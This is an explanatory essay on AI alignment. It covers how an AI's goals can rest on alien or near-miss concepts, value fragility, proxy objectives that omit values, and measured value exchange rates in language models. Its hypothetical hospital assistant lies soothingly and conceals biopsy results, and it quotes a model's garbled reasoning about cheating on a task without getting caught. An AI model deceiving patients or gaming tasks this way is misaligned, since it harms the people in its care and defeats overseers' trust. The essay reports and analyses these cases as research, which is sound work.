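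These replies are convincing about what a capable AI could know. People have no sense of echolocation, but zoologists have a good concept of it. The replies don't establish what an AI would want, though. The commenter who makes the argument from prediction sees little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble the human values it represents. An AI might use an accurate concept of human happiness to predict people but have a goal built on a different concept.

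An AI that could outwit humanity soon would probably need to share many human concepts, though its goal could still rest on one that it did not share. Another participant in the discussion points out that if an AI's concepts had nothing in common with human ones, as the more extreme view holds, it could not learn from human science, because it would not understand the books. It also could not easily manipulate people, and it would have to work out physics for itself, which takes experiments and time.

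The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* instead distinguishes everyday concepts from theoretical ones. It argues that an advanced AI that has learned everyday concepts such as "dog" and "table" will probably keep them, because there may be no better way to identify dogs than by the features people use. On this view, theoretical concepts are much more likely to become alien, because humans have replaced most of their physics since the ancient Greeks but kept their concept of a dog. The essay also predicts that AIs will invent specialised concepts for new activities, as people invented "pawn" when they invented chess.

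This appears to conflict with Yudkowsky's guess about electrons. But an AI could learn human physics first and replace it later, and then any goal it had stated in the old terms might no longer have a clear meaning.

### When the picture of the world changes

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers what happens to an agent's goal when the agent adopts a new ontology. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects. The agent still wants to achieve its goal, but it can no longer tell which states of the world would do so.

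Something similar can happen to human goals. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* mentions people who care what happens to ghosts. An AI that tried to help these people would be in a difficult position once it realised that ghosts don't exist.

One solution is to translate the goal. Suppose the agent can estimate the probability that a state n in its new model corresponds to a state o in its old one. It can then value each new state by averaging over the old states that it might correspond to:

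new value of n = the sum, over all old states o, of P(o given n) × old value of o.

Finding the probabilities is the hard part. The paper's method searches for two translations, one in each direction, that make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, both about what each action will lead to and about what the agent will observe.

The paper tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and it wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five. The best translation from ten runs of a search program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, and split the middle square of the five almost equally between the two middle squares of the four. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right end, as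 one would hope.

The same translation would have worked less well for a goal elsewhere in the corridor. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. After translation, the fourth of the five squares would be worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The agent would now have a second target, worth about half as much as the first, although nobody had decided that it should.

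de Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for a certain class of models, and the computation becomes impractical when they are large. An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, because those remain the same whatever theory it adopts. He finds this unsatisfactory, since people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes they want. The goal would be stable, but it would have foreign content.

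Carlsmith raises the same problem for honesty. If an AI's concept of lying depended on something like Newtonian mechanics, the concept might stop applying properly when the AI began to think in something like quantum terms. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes such a change from learning that a particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido. An AI could decide that there are no such things as dogs or human beings, and a rule against harming human beings might then no longer restrain it. The essay leaves open how serious this would be in practice.

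Human goals have survived changes in scientific theory fairly well. Physicists who accept quantum mechanics still set their thermostats, because temperature remains a useful concept even though the theory underneath it has changed. Goals stated in everyday terms may survive in AIs for the same reason. But an AI could also start with exactly the concept its developers intended, translate it slightly wrongly into a new theory, and end up with a near-miss concept even though training had worked.

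### Could a concept be beyond human understanding?

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that some people or other creatures might think in terms wholly different from one's own. He treated a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so a wholly alien scheme would belong to speakers whose language nobody could translate into a human one.

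Davidson asked what could show that such creatures had a language. To work out what speakers mean, an interpreter has to assume that they share most of the interpreter's beliefs. For example, if someone says the same word whenever it rains, the interpreter can guess that it means "rain", but only by assuming that the speaker has noticed the weather. If no such assumption ever produces a translation, the interpreter has no evidence that the noises mean anything. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* explains, Davidson concluded that an interpreter could never be justified in saying that someone else's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike the interpreter's own.

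This threatens the claim that humans could not grasp any of an AI's concepts, but not the claim that they merely lack some of them. The nurses who learn to spot the assistant's nameless condition have in effect translated a concept they lacked. Near-misses also depend on the agreement that Davidson thought necessary, because we can recognise schmonesty as a departure from honesty only if the two usually coincide.

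Davidson also discussed partial failures of translation, and his argument there does complicate near-misses. When two speakers disagree, an interpreter can say either that they mean different things or that they believe different things. Suppose the hospital assistant calls its soothing lie "honest". It might mean schmonest, or it might mean honest and have a false belief about the biopsy. Davidson held that no general principle forces a choice between such explanations. In practice, however, researchers could get evidence about the assistant's beliefs by checking whether it had read the chart.

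Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AIs could have contents that do not match any human ones. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and much else, and finds a crucial factor. The instances it gives are some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. People might have no word for what these have in common, and might struggle even to work out what sort of thing to look for.

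People who lack one of an AI's concepts still know that the AI is sorting things into a category, so they may be able to learn the category from examples or find a similar one of their own. Cappelen and Dever describe a more radical case, in which an AI draws maps and keeps improving its methods. It adopts unfamiliar geometries, mixes space with time and politics, and uses symbols whose meanings each depend on all the others. Eventually people might be unable to recognise the results as maps.

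They make two replies to Davidson. First, an interpreter might see that an AI is sorting objects intelligently but find no human category that matches how it sorts them. Second, an interpreter using Davidson's method looks for beliefs and desires, or for rational action, and an AI might have none of these.

The second reply is little help to anyone worried about an incomprehensible goal, because a system without desires would not want anything incomprehensible, at least in the ordinary sense of "want". The first reply is more useful. The hospital's staff might notice that patients reliably ended up in whatever condition the assistant's own detector picked out, and that the assistant overcame obstacles to get them there. They would then have good evidence that the assistant had a goal, even if they didn't understand it.

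People could even name a concept they lack. Cappelen and Dever suggest the word "gloobish", which could mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". A nurse could use this word correctly in a patient's notes without knowing what gloobish patients have in common. For people to acquire the AI's concept, "gloobish" would have to mean the feature itself, and Cappelen and Dever think it is much less clear how to bring that about. Another option is to look for a human concept that is close enough to the AI's, or that partly overlaps with it. For a rule against harming people, Cappelen and Dever suggest checking whether facts about human flourishing determine what the AI's nearest concept to harm applies to.

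Eklund objects that many of these concepts are not very alien. A category that includes patients, birds and weather is peculiar, like "grue", but it can still be true or false of an object. He does think some such categories might be too strange for people to learn in practice. He reserves the word "alien" for languages with a different structure, such as one without names and predicates, or one whose statements are neither true nor false. He believes these are possible too, mainly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing.

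Eklund also shows that a sentence can look alien but have an ordinary meaning. "Socrates Plato" is not a sentence in English, but another language might have a rule that putting two names together means they belong to the same person. Conversely, an AI might write sentences in fluent English whose meanings work quite differently from ours.

This is a reason for caution about transcripts such as one that Carlsmith read aloud in a talk. A model considering whether to cheat on a task wrote "they parted illusions—they parted disclaim marinade". The words are strange, but they might be garbled shorthand for ordinary thoughts about getting caught.

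Davidson's argument applies to concepts with no translation at all, so it does not rule out a concept whose translation is too long. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes an extreme case in which a faithful version of a human concept would not fit inside the AI, but his more realistic worry is that the translation would be long and would therefore need great precision. Translating an AI's concept into human terms could have the same problem. A definition with ten million clauses or a list of the network's adjustable values might capture the concept exactly, but nobody could learn to think with either. The most plausible incomprehensible concepts are of this sort.

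### What ants would make of a farm

Conitzer considers options that humans lack the concepts to think of. No human can give an example of one, so he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve ant interests, as ants understand them.

In one of his scenarios, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease starts to kill the colonies, the humans carry on with these tasks because nobody has asked them to study disease. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them next to the colonies and spear them, sometimes too late to protect the colony. The ants would be horrified if they understood, but they have no concept of a farm and could not follow an explanation.

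If ants can understand anything, they could understand the humans' goal in this second scenario, which is dead anteaters, but not the method. People could likewise understand an AI's goal without understanding what it did to achieve it.

Other scenarios show a problem with the goal itself. In one, Conitzer limits the humans to actions that ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they cannot develop a drug against the fungus. In another, the humans treat the anthill as sacred but may change anything else, and they fill other planets with laboratories that protect anthills that must always stay the same.

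Finally, a council of humans tries to decide what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. It concludes that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, since ants that could consider such an offer would be very different from real ones. An AI that sincerely tried to give people what they want could face the same difficulty. It would have to extend human concepts to situations they were never meant to cover, and people might be unable to judge whether it had done so correctly.

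AI may never be as far above humans as humans are above ants. Conitzer considers that a superintelligence might understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute to its decisions, with effort and help. He finds it more plausible that language, culture and assistance from AI will keep extending what humans can understand, but he sees no reason to be confident that everything important will come within reach. His evidence is that quantum physics still defies intuition after a century.

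Quantum physics also shows how far people can get without intuition. Physicists can state its laws exactly and use them to design electronics, so humans could write down and check a goal expressed in quantum terms.

### Concepts found in trained networks

Researchers have found that networks use features that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) was an early demonstration. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images of ten kinds of object, and changed each one very slightly so that an image classifier mistook it for something else. The classifier might label a picture of a dog as a cat, for example, even though any person would still see a dog. They then labelled the pictures with the classifier's mistakes and trained a new classifier on them.

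To a human, this training set would look mislabeled. But the new classifier correctly identified 63.3% of unseen ordinary photographs, compared with 95.3% for a classifier with normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the researchers chose the false labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, got the same wrong label. Anything the classifier learned from the visible dog would then make it less accurate, but it still scored 43.7%. The invisible patterns must therefore carry information about what is in a photograph.

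The classifier used these patterns to predict labels and did not try to produce them. They could become part of a goal if a network that relied on similar patterns scored another AI's work. An AI that learned to produce whatever earned a high score might then aim at patterns that no human judge could perceive. The experiment does not test this, but it shows that training on a task as ordinary as recognising animals can produce the necessary concepts.

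Chess provides evidence of concepts that people lack but can learn. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that distinguished the moves it preferred from inferior alternatives. They kept a pattern only if example positions could teach it to a weaker version of AlphaZero and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

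Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a new set of positions. All four did better on the new set, although nobody had defined the concepts for them. With so few players, practice or luck could account for some of the improvement. AlphaZero used the concepts to choose good moves, and its goal was to win, which every chess player understands. The study is therefore evidence that a system can use unfamiliar concepts as means to a goal, but not that it can want one for its own sake.

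Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words to describe the concepts models use and to convey human concepts to models more precisely. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, tests a way of making such words. The researchers added an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, using example answers with a certain quality, such as brevity, flattery or being wrong. Including the word in a request then made the model's answers show that quality.

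The researchers also asked the model what its new words meant, then replaced the words in requests with its explanations to see whether they had the same effect. Some did, including a few that made no sense to a human reader. For a word that stood for short answers, the model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking it for a "lack" answer did make its answers shorter. The model's concept of "lack" thus seems to differ from the English one, but too slightly for anyone to notice in normal conversation. The concept affects how the model carries out a request, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the model pursues lack as a goal in itself.

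## How can familiar values add up to a strange goal?

The hospital assistant with strange weighting wants patients to be calm and to survive, as a nurse does, but it trades one for the other at a rate she would reject. In the extreme case, an AI gives some human value a weight of zero and keeps the rest.

Yudkowsky described several such omissions in *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 blog post. In the best-known one, a mind has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever. A person might love to have that experience once, but this mind values the billionth replay as much as the first, so it never has a reason to try anything else.

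Another of Yudkowsky's imaginary minds wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. He also imagines a machine that values everything people value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He is not sure such a machine is possible.

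He concludes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss would make the whole future worthless, though he does not claim this about every dimension. A future without chess would presumably be poorer but still good. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list, and adds that people might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three things.

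Yudkowsky argues that trying new things is useful only up to a point, so a superintelligence would not necessarily get bored. Someone who moves to a new town might try a dozen restaurants, pick the best and eat there from then on. An efficient maximiser would explore in this way without liking novelty, and would stop when further search was no longer useful. People want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky considers an accident of evolution. Human boredom is also selective, since hardly anyone tires of breathing. An AI could therefore have the wrong form of boredom, which would be a near-miss concept rather than a missing value.

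The value fragility thesis is broader than the one about boredom. It holds that strongly optimising slightly wrong values produces a world that is almost worthless by the right values. Whether this is true depends partly on what "slightly wrong" means, as a small calculation helps to show.

### Twelve hours on a ward

Suppose the hospital assistant divides twelve hours of nursing time a day between treating patients, comforting them and explaining their illnesses to them. If these get a, b and c hours, the intended utility, a number that is higher the better the day went by the developers' standards, is

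ln a + ln b + ln c,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the time spent on any of the three adds the same amount, so going from one hour to two helps as much as going from four to eight. The best split is four hours each, with a utility of 4.16.

Now suppose training gave the assistant the same three values with weights of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 on the logarithms. Its best split gives each activity a share of the time equal to its weight, because moving a minute from one activity to another then gains nothing. The assistant therefore spends 6 hours on treatment, 5.88 on comfort and 0.12 on explanation, which is about seven minutes. The intended utility drops to 1.44. Fewer than five hours, divided as the developers intended, would have achieved the same utility, so the strange weights waste about 60% of the nursing time.

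If explanation has zero weight and the other two have equal weights, the split is 6, 6 and 0. The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so this outcome is unboundedly bad.

A different assistant has weights that look almost perfect, 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, but its goal is linear because it multiplies the weights by the hours themselves instead of the logarithms of the hours. Another hour of treatment is always worth slightly more to it than an hour of anything else, however much treatment the patients have already had, so it spends all twelve hours on treatment.

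| What the assistant maximises | Hours of treatment, comfort and explanation | Intended utility | Product of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln a + ln b + ln c | 4, 4, 4 | 4.16 | 64 |
| 0.5 ln a + 0.49 ln b + 0.01 ln c | 6, 5.88, 0.12 | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 ln a + 0.5 ln b | 6, 6, 0 | Unboundedly low | 0 |
| 0.34a + 0.33b + 0.33c | 12, 0, 0 | Unboundedly low | 0 |

The shape of a utility function matters as well as its weights, so someone who compared only the weights would wrongly trust the last assistant much more than the second.

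Extra resources make the difference larger. If the same patients had 1,200 hours of nursing time, the assistant with weights of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 would spend 12 hours on explanation, three times as much as the developers could give it when they had only twelve hours to divide. The linear assistant would still spend none. A powerful AI with strange weights might therefore leave people rather well off if its values had diminishing returns.

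The shape of the intended utility matters too. Adding the logarithms of the hours ranks the splits in the same order as multiplying the hours, and a product is zero if any of its factors is zero. This is close to Yudkowsky's picture, in which a future without consciousness is worth nothing however good it is otherwise. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also considers value as a product of factors, and argues that an excellent future is fragile even when humans make the mistakes. But not everything people value works like this. If the developers' utility were the sum of the hours, twelve hours of treatment would be as good as four hours of each activity, even though it leaves out explanation.

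### What happens to the values an AI leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves general results about objectives that omit some of what a human values. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, all of which the human values. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

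The model assumes that the human's utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises, and that the same is true of the proxy for the attributes it includes. It also assumes that the attributes depend on the same limited resources, so they cannot all keep rising forever, and that each has a minimum value.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could get a better score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final. On the ward, an assistant whose goal omits explanation therefore spends zero hours on it, even though the goal doesn't penalize explaining things.

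This alone does not make the final state a bad one, since the floor might be comfortable or the gains elsewhere might compensate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which harm is guaranteed. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as u is compact. This means roughly that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes the human's utility down to any given u or below, however low u is, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The theorem also includes the converse, that without compactness the guarantee of harm fails for some proxies.

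Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. The utility gained per unit of resources used on an attribute must never rise as the attribute grows, and must eventually approach zero. The human's utility and the total resources used must also each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the resources needed to raise an attribute must never become negligible. The condition fails if utility and resource use are each just the sum of the attributes themselves, because the robot can then swap one attribute for another indefinitely without making the human worse off.

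This result depends heavily on the floor. If hospital rules guaranteed two hours of explanation a day, the assistant that ignores explanation would choose 5, 5 and 2 hours. The intended utility would then be 3.91, close to the ideal 4.16, even though the assistant's goal had not changed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the proxy because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimises, overall utility first rises, then levels off and falls, and the same happens with every other pair of attributes. A trial that ended early would have made the proxy look successful.

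The paper also suggests two remedies. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy tracks the human's utility exactly, but the robot would need to know which attributes to leave alone. Alternatively, the human can keep replacing the proxy as circumstances change. With both measures and some further assumptions, the world converges on the best state the human could have. The theorem about unlimited harm applies to a fixed objective, and only to values that the AI omits, not those to which it gives a small weight.

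A weight that is too high can be just as harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate stage to reach its real goal. The goal is worth a reward of M, but after reaching it the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives the intermediate stage a reward of a twentieth of M, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay at that stage for good, because collecting the smaller reward at every step gives a higher average than occasionally reaching the goal.

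The hospital assistant could make this mistake with treatment, which patients want as a means to recovery. If the assistant valued treatment slightly for its own sake, and a long time passed between one patient's recovery and the next patient's arrival, it would do better by its own standards to keep treating the patient and never cure her.

### Are humans fragile to one another?

Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* describes extremal Goodhart as the closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility in general. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable when people aim at it. Two utility functions may agree well across ordinary situations but diverge in the much larger range of possible worlds that a powerful optimiser searches. The world that scores highest on the slightly wrong function might then be no better by the right function than a world picked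 at random.

Carlsmith does not think this is airtight, because it needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. In the ward, for example, a linear goal and a logarithmic one both favour more treatment when patients have had none, but diverge when patients have had plenty.

His main objection is that the argument applies to humans too. Some of his friends would be content with a future that repeated the best experience over and over, or with one where people lived happily inside machines that only simulated contact with the world. Both are among Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise the balance of happiness over suffering, agree about most everyday matters with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. But the classical utilitarian's ideal world is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarian's might be empty.

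Carlsmith takes this argument further. Two people who both wanted to fill the universe with pleasure might have slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each would then see the other's universe as little better than one full of paperclips. Anyone who took the argument seriously enough would distrust even their own future self, whose values might have changed after reading a book or falling in love. Yudkowsky does not hold this view, but Carlsmith thinks an argument that leads to it probably needs some limit.

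Carlsmith accepts that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another, which is the obvious reply to the argument. Humans have similar bodies, genes and ways of growing up. But he points out that nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to keep the argument from applying to people.

The ward example suggests why similarity may not be enough. Suppose two nurses have linear goals, one with weights of 0.34 on treatment and 0.33 on comfort, and the other with those two weights reversed. Each weight differs by only a hundredth, yet the first nurse would spend all twelve hours on treatment and the second would spend them all on comfort. Two nurses with logarithmic goals could disagree far more and still each give the other's patients some of everything. So the reply needs a claim about the shape of human and AI values as well as the distance between them. Carlsmith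 comes close to this when he considers whether people's selfish wants might saturate, leaving room for more generous ones. He also asks whether, if saturation solves the problem for humans, developers could make an AI's values saturate too.

Carlsmith also notes that some values are not fragile in this way. An AI that mainly wanted to prevent suffering would not need the rest of human values to do so. An AI that cared at least a little about how things went by other people's standards would leave something for them, though he allows that the right kind of care may be hard to achieve. Many people also expect a balance of power between several AIs to help, but he has not seen a strong explanation of why it would.

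The economist Robin Hanson compares AIs with future humans in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. He suspects that they regard changes in the values of descendants other than AIs as minor or unimportant. But if small differences were enough to ruin the future, the ordinary drift of values over many generations would be a disaster too.

Carlsmith nevertheless grants, for the sake of argument, that a long-term goal would have to be exactly right if a superintelligence optimised the whole future for it, though he thinks an AI's motives can be safe without being exact. Yudkowsky has since said that close misses are not his main worry. Neither side has evidence about how much weight real AIs give to each value.

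### How many lives for one?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), a group led by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, tried to measure those weights. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models and asked which outcome they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they always presented each pair in both orders.

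Models do not always give the same answer, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts a number into a probability by means of the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match all the answers. If no values match them well, the model's preferences do not fit together.

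The larger models' preferences were mostly consistent. In the most capable models, fewer than 1% of the cases checked were cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. Different models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew. The researchers suspect this is because the models' training data overlap.

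To find exchange rates, the researchers varied the quantities. They asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and for each country fitted the curve

utility of N lives = a ln N + b.

They could then ask how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. It traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist's life, and ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

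This would be a very pure case of strange weighting. GPT-4o was choosing between outcomes that people care about, but it traded them off at rates that hardly anyone would defend. The utility curve is also odd because it is logarithmic, so saving 20 lives instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000.

The logarithm also makes the exchange rates delicate. If two countries have the same a, the number of lives in the first that equal one life in the second is

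exp((b for the second − b for the first) / a).

A rate of ten to one therefore requires a difference in b of only 2.3 times a. If a model's preferences depended little on numbers, a would be small, and even a slight preference for one country would produce an enormous exchange rate. The ten-to-one figure may reflect insensitivity to numbers as much as a low value placed on Americans.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options or placed the question after a long software task. In larger models, the researchers could also predict the utilities from the network's internal activity almost as accurately as from its answers, which they take as evidence that the models represent the utilities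 internally. Training can change these utilities. After the researchers trained a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Do the rates belong to the model?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o's exchange rates came from being forced to pick a side. They asked the model to compare lives in 11 countries, first on a four-point scale where every option favoured one country or the other. This reproduced the unequal values. When the scale had a fifth, middle option for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

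Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the format, rather than revealing stable preferences. Their other experiments, on five leading models, support this. Reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the results by more than a typical difference between countries. Models also rated job applicants' cover letters differently when they had to give reasons first.

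Mazeika and colleagues partly answer the objection that forced choices create preferences a model doesn't otherwise have. They found that when GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome is listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, so an indifferent model should look indifferent. They also anticipated that GPT-4o might deny favouring any country if asked outright, and giving it a scale with a neutral point is close to asking outright.

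Both results could be right. GPT-4o may have a strong trained habit of calling lives equal and also a preference for some lives over others that affects its choice only when it cannot stay neutral. Which one matters depends on the situation. An assistant that has to choose a patient for the last free bed is closer to the forced choice, although it could still suggest drawing lots.

Work in 2026 extended the question to newer models and more realistic settings. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for instance, applies the same method to preferences about teaching. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier checks changed only the wording of a question or the irrelevant text around it, not the model's task. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay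 or a video blog script, and also without any such task. The models could reason before they answered.

Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same under these changes. The order within a single topic often changed, and the exchange rates, including those between lives in different regions, shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. The formula for exchange rates helps explain how the rates can shift this much while the broad order holds. A rate is multiplied by 2.47 when the difference in b changes by only 0.9 times a, which is far too little to make a model prefer an asteroid impact to a kayak.

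Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or the longer life expectancy. Choices differed significantly between pairs of contexts in 37% of the comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive, with 15. Greater capability therefore did not bring more stable weights, although the earlier results on coherence might have suggested it would.

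A model that writes a video script may be guessing what the presenter would say, as a speechwriter does. Trhlik and colleagues used tasks instead of explicit role-play to reduce this problem, but the video script still makes the model speak in someone else's voice. So some of the shifts may be changes in whose values the model is expressing.

How often a model gives a particular answer can also change when the prompt stays the same. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment on moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 30% of the time, then 14% nine days later with the same prompt and model. The earlier experiment had found 41.5% on the trolley problem with the same version of the model. Changes in how OpenAI runs the model might explain the difference.

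These studies support the idea that language models have priorities, in the sense that they reliably rank large goods above small ones, but give much less support to any particular exchange rate, whether ten to one or one to one. They also measure choices in hypothetical questions, and an assistant may act on different rates in actual use. To learn how its assistant weighs calm against survival, a hospital would have to study how the assistant handles real patients' test results when patients ask for them.

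## What if the AI has no single stable goal?

If a model's exchange rates change between a school essay and a video script, it may have no fixed set of weights on the things it values. The hospital assistant could similarly lack a fixed idea of its main job.

Incoherent behaviour varies from run to run in the same situation, so no single goal explains it. For example, an assistant might disclose the same biopsy result six times out of ten. Context-bound drives are motives that reliably influence behaviour in some situations and are absent in others. An assistant with such drives might disclose bad results only to patients who ask aloud. Staff who noticed this pattern could predict what the assistant would do and tell patients to ask aloud.

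How random an assistant's behavior looks depends partly on what people record about each case. If all four concealments happened at night, they would look random in a log that didn't record times.

Some of the randomness in language models comes from outside the network. The network gives each possible next word a probability, and separate software then picks one, usually partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely word. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that repeating its tool-using tasks at a temperature of zero gave almost no new information. At that setting, the assistant that disclosed six times out of ten might disclose every time, but a trivial change in the patient's wording could make it conceal every time.

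### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's failure is consistent and how much is random. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

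Suppose three agents each try to hit a target number. The first always lands 1 too high. The second lands 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The third always lands 1 too high in setting X and 1 too low in setting Y.

| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 or −1 at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 in X and −1 in Y, each setting measured separately | 1 | 0 | 0 |
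| +1 in X and −1 in Y, both settings pooled equally | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total error is 1 in every row, so it does not distinguish the agents. Anyone who knows the setting can predict the last agent exactly, but the pooled figure makes that agent look as random as one that tosses a coin.

Some pooling of this kind occurs in the study itself. On two of its benchmarks, the 30 answers to each question came from ten different prompts, with three answers to each. The prompts put different worked examples before the question. For squared errors,

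total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between the prompts' averages.

The last term would be large for a model that reliably gave one answer after some examples and a different answer after others. Error-incoherence includes both terms, so a high score can come from behaviour that depends on the context as well as from chance.

### What longer reasoning does to mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about an AI's attitude to its own survival and to changes in its objectives. In SWE-bench, the models repaired real software, and the team recorded which automatic tests the repaired code passed. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers or attempts for each question or task.

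The most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as the rest, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

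As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy.

In another experiment, on a task more like pursuing a goal, researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means that with size they improved faster at heading for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

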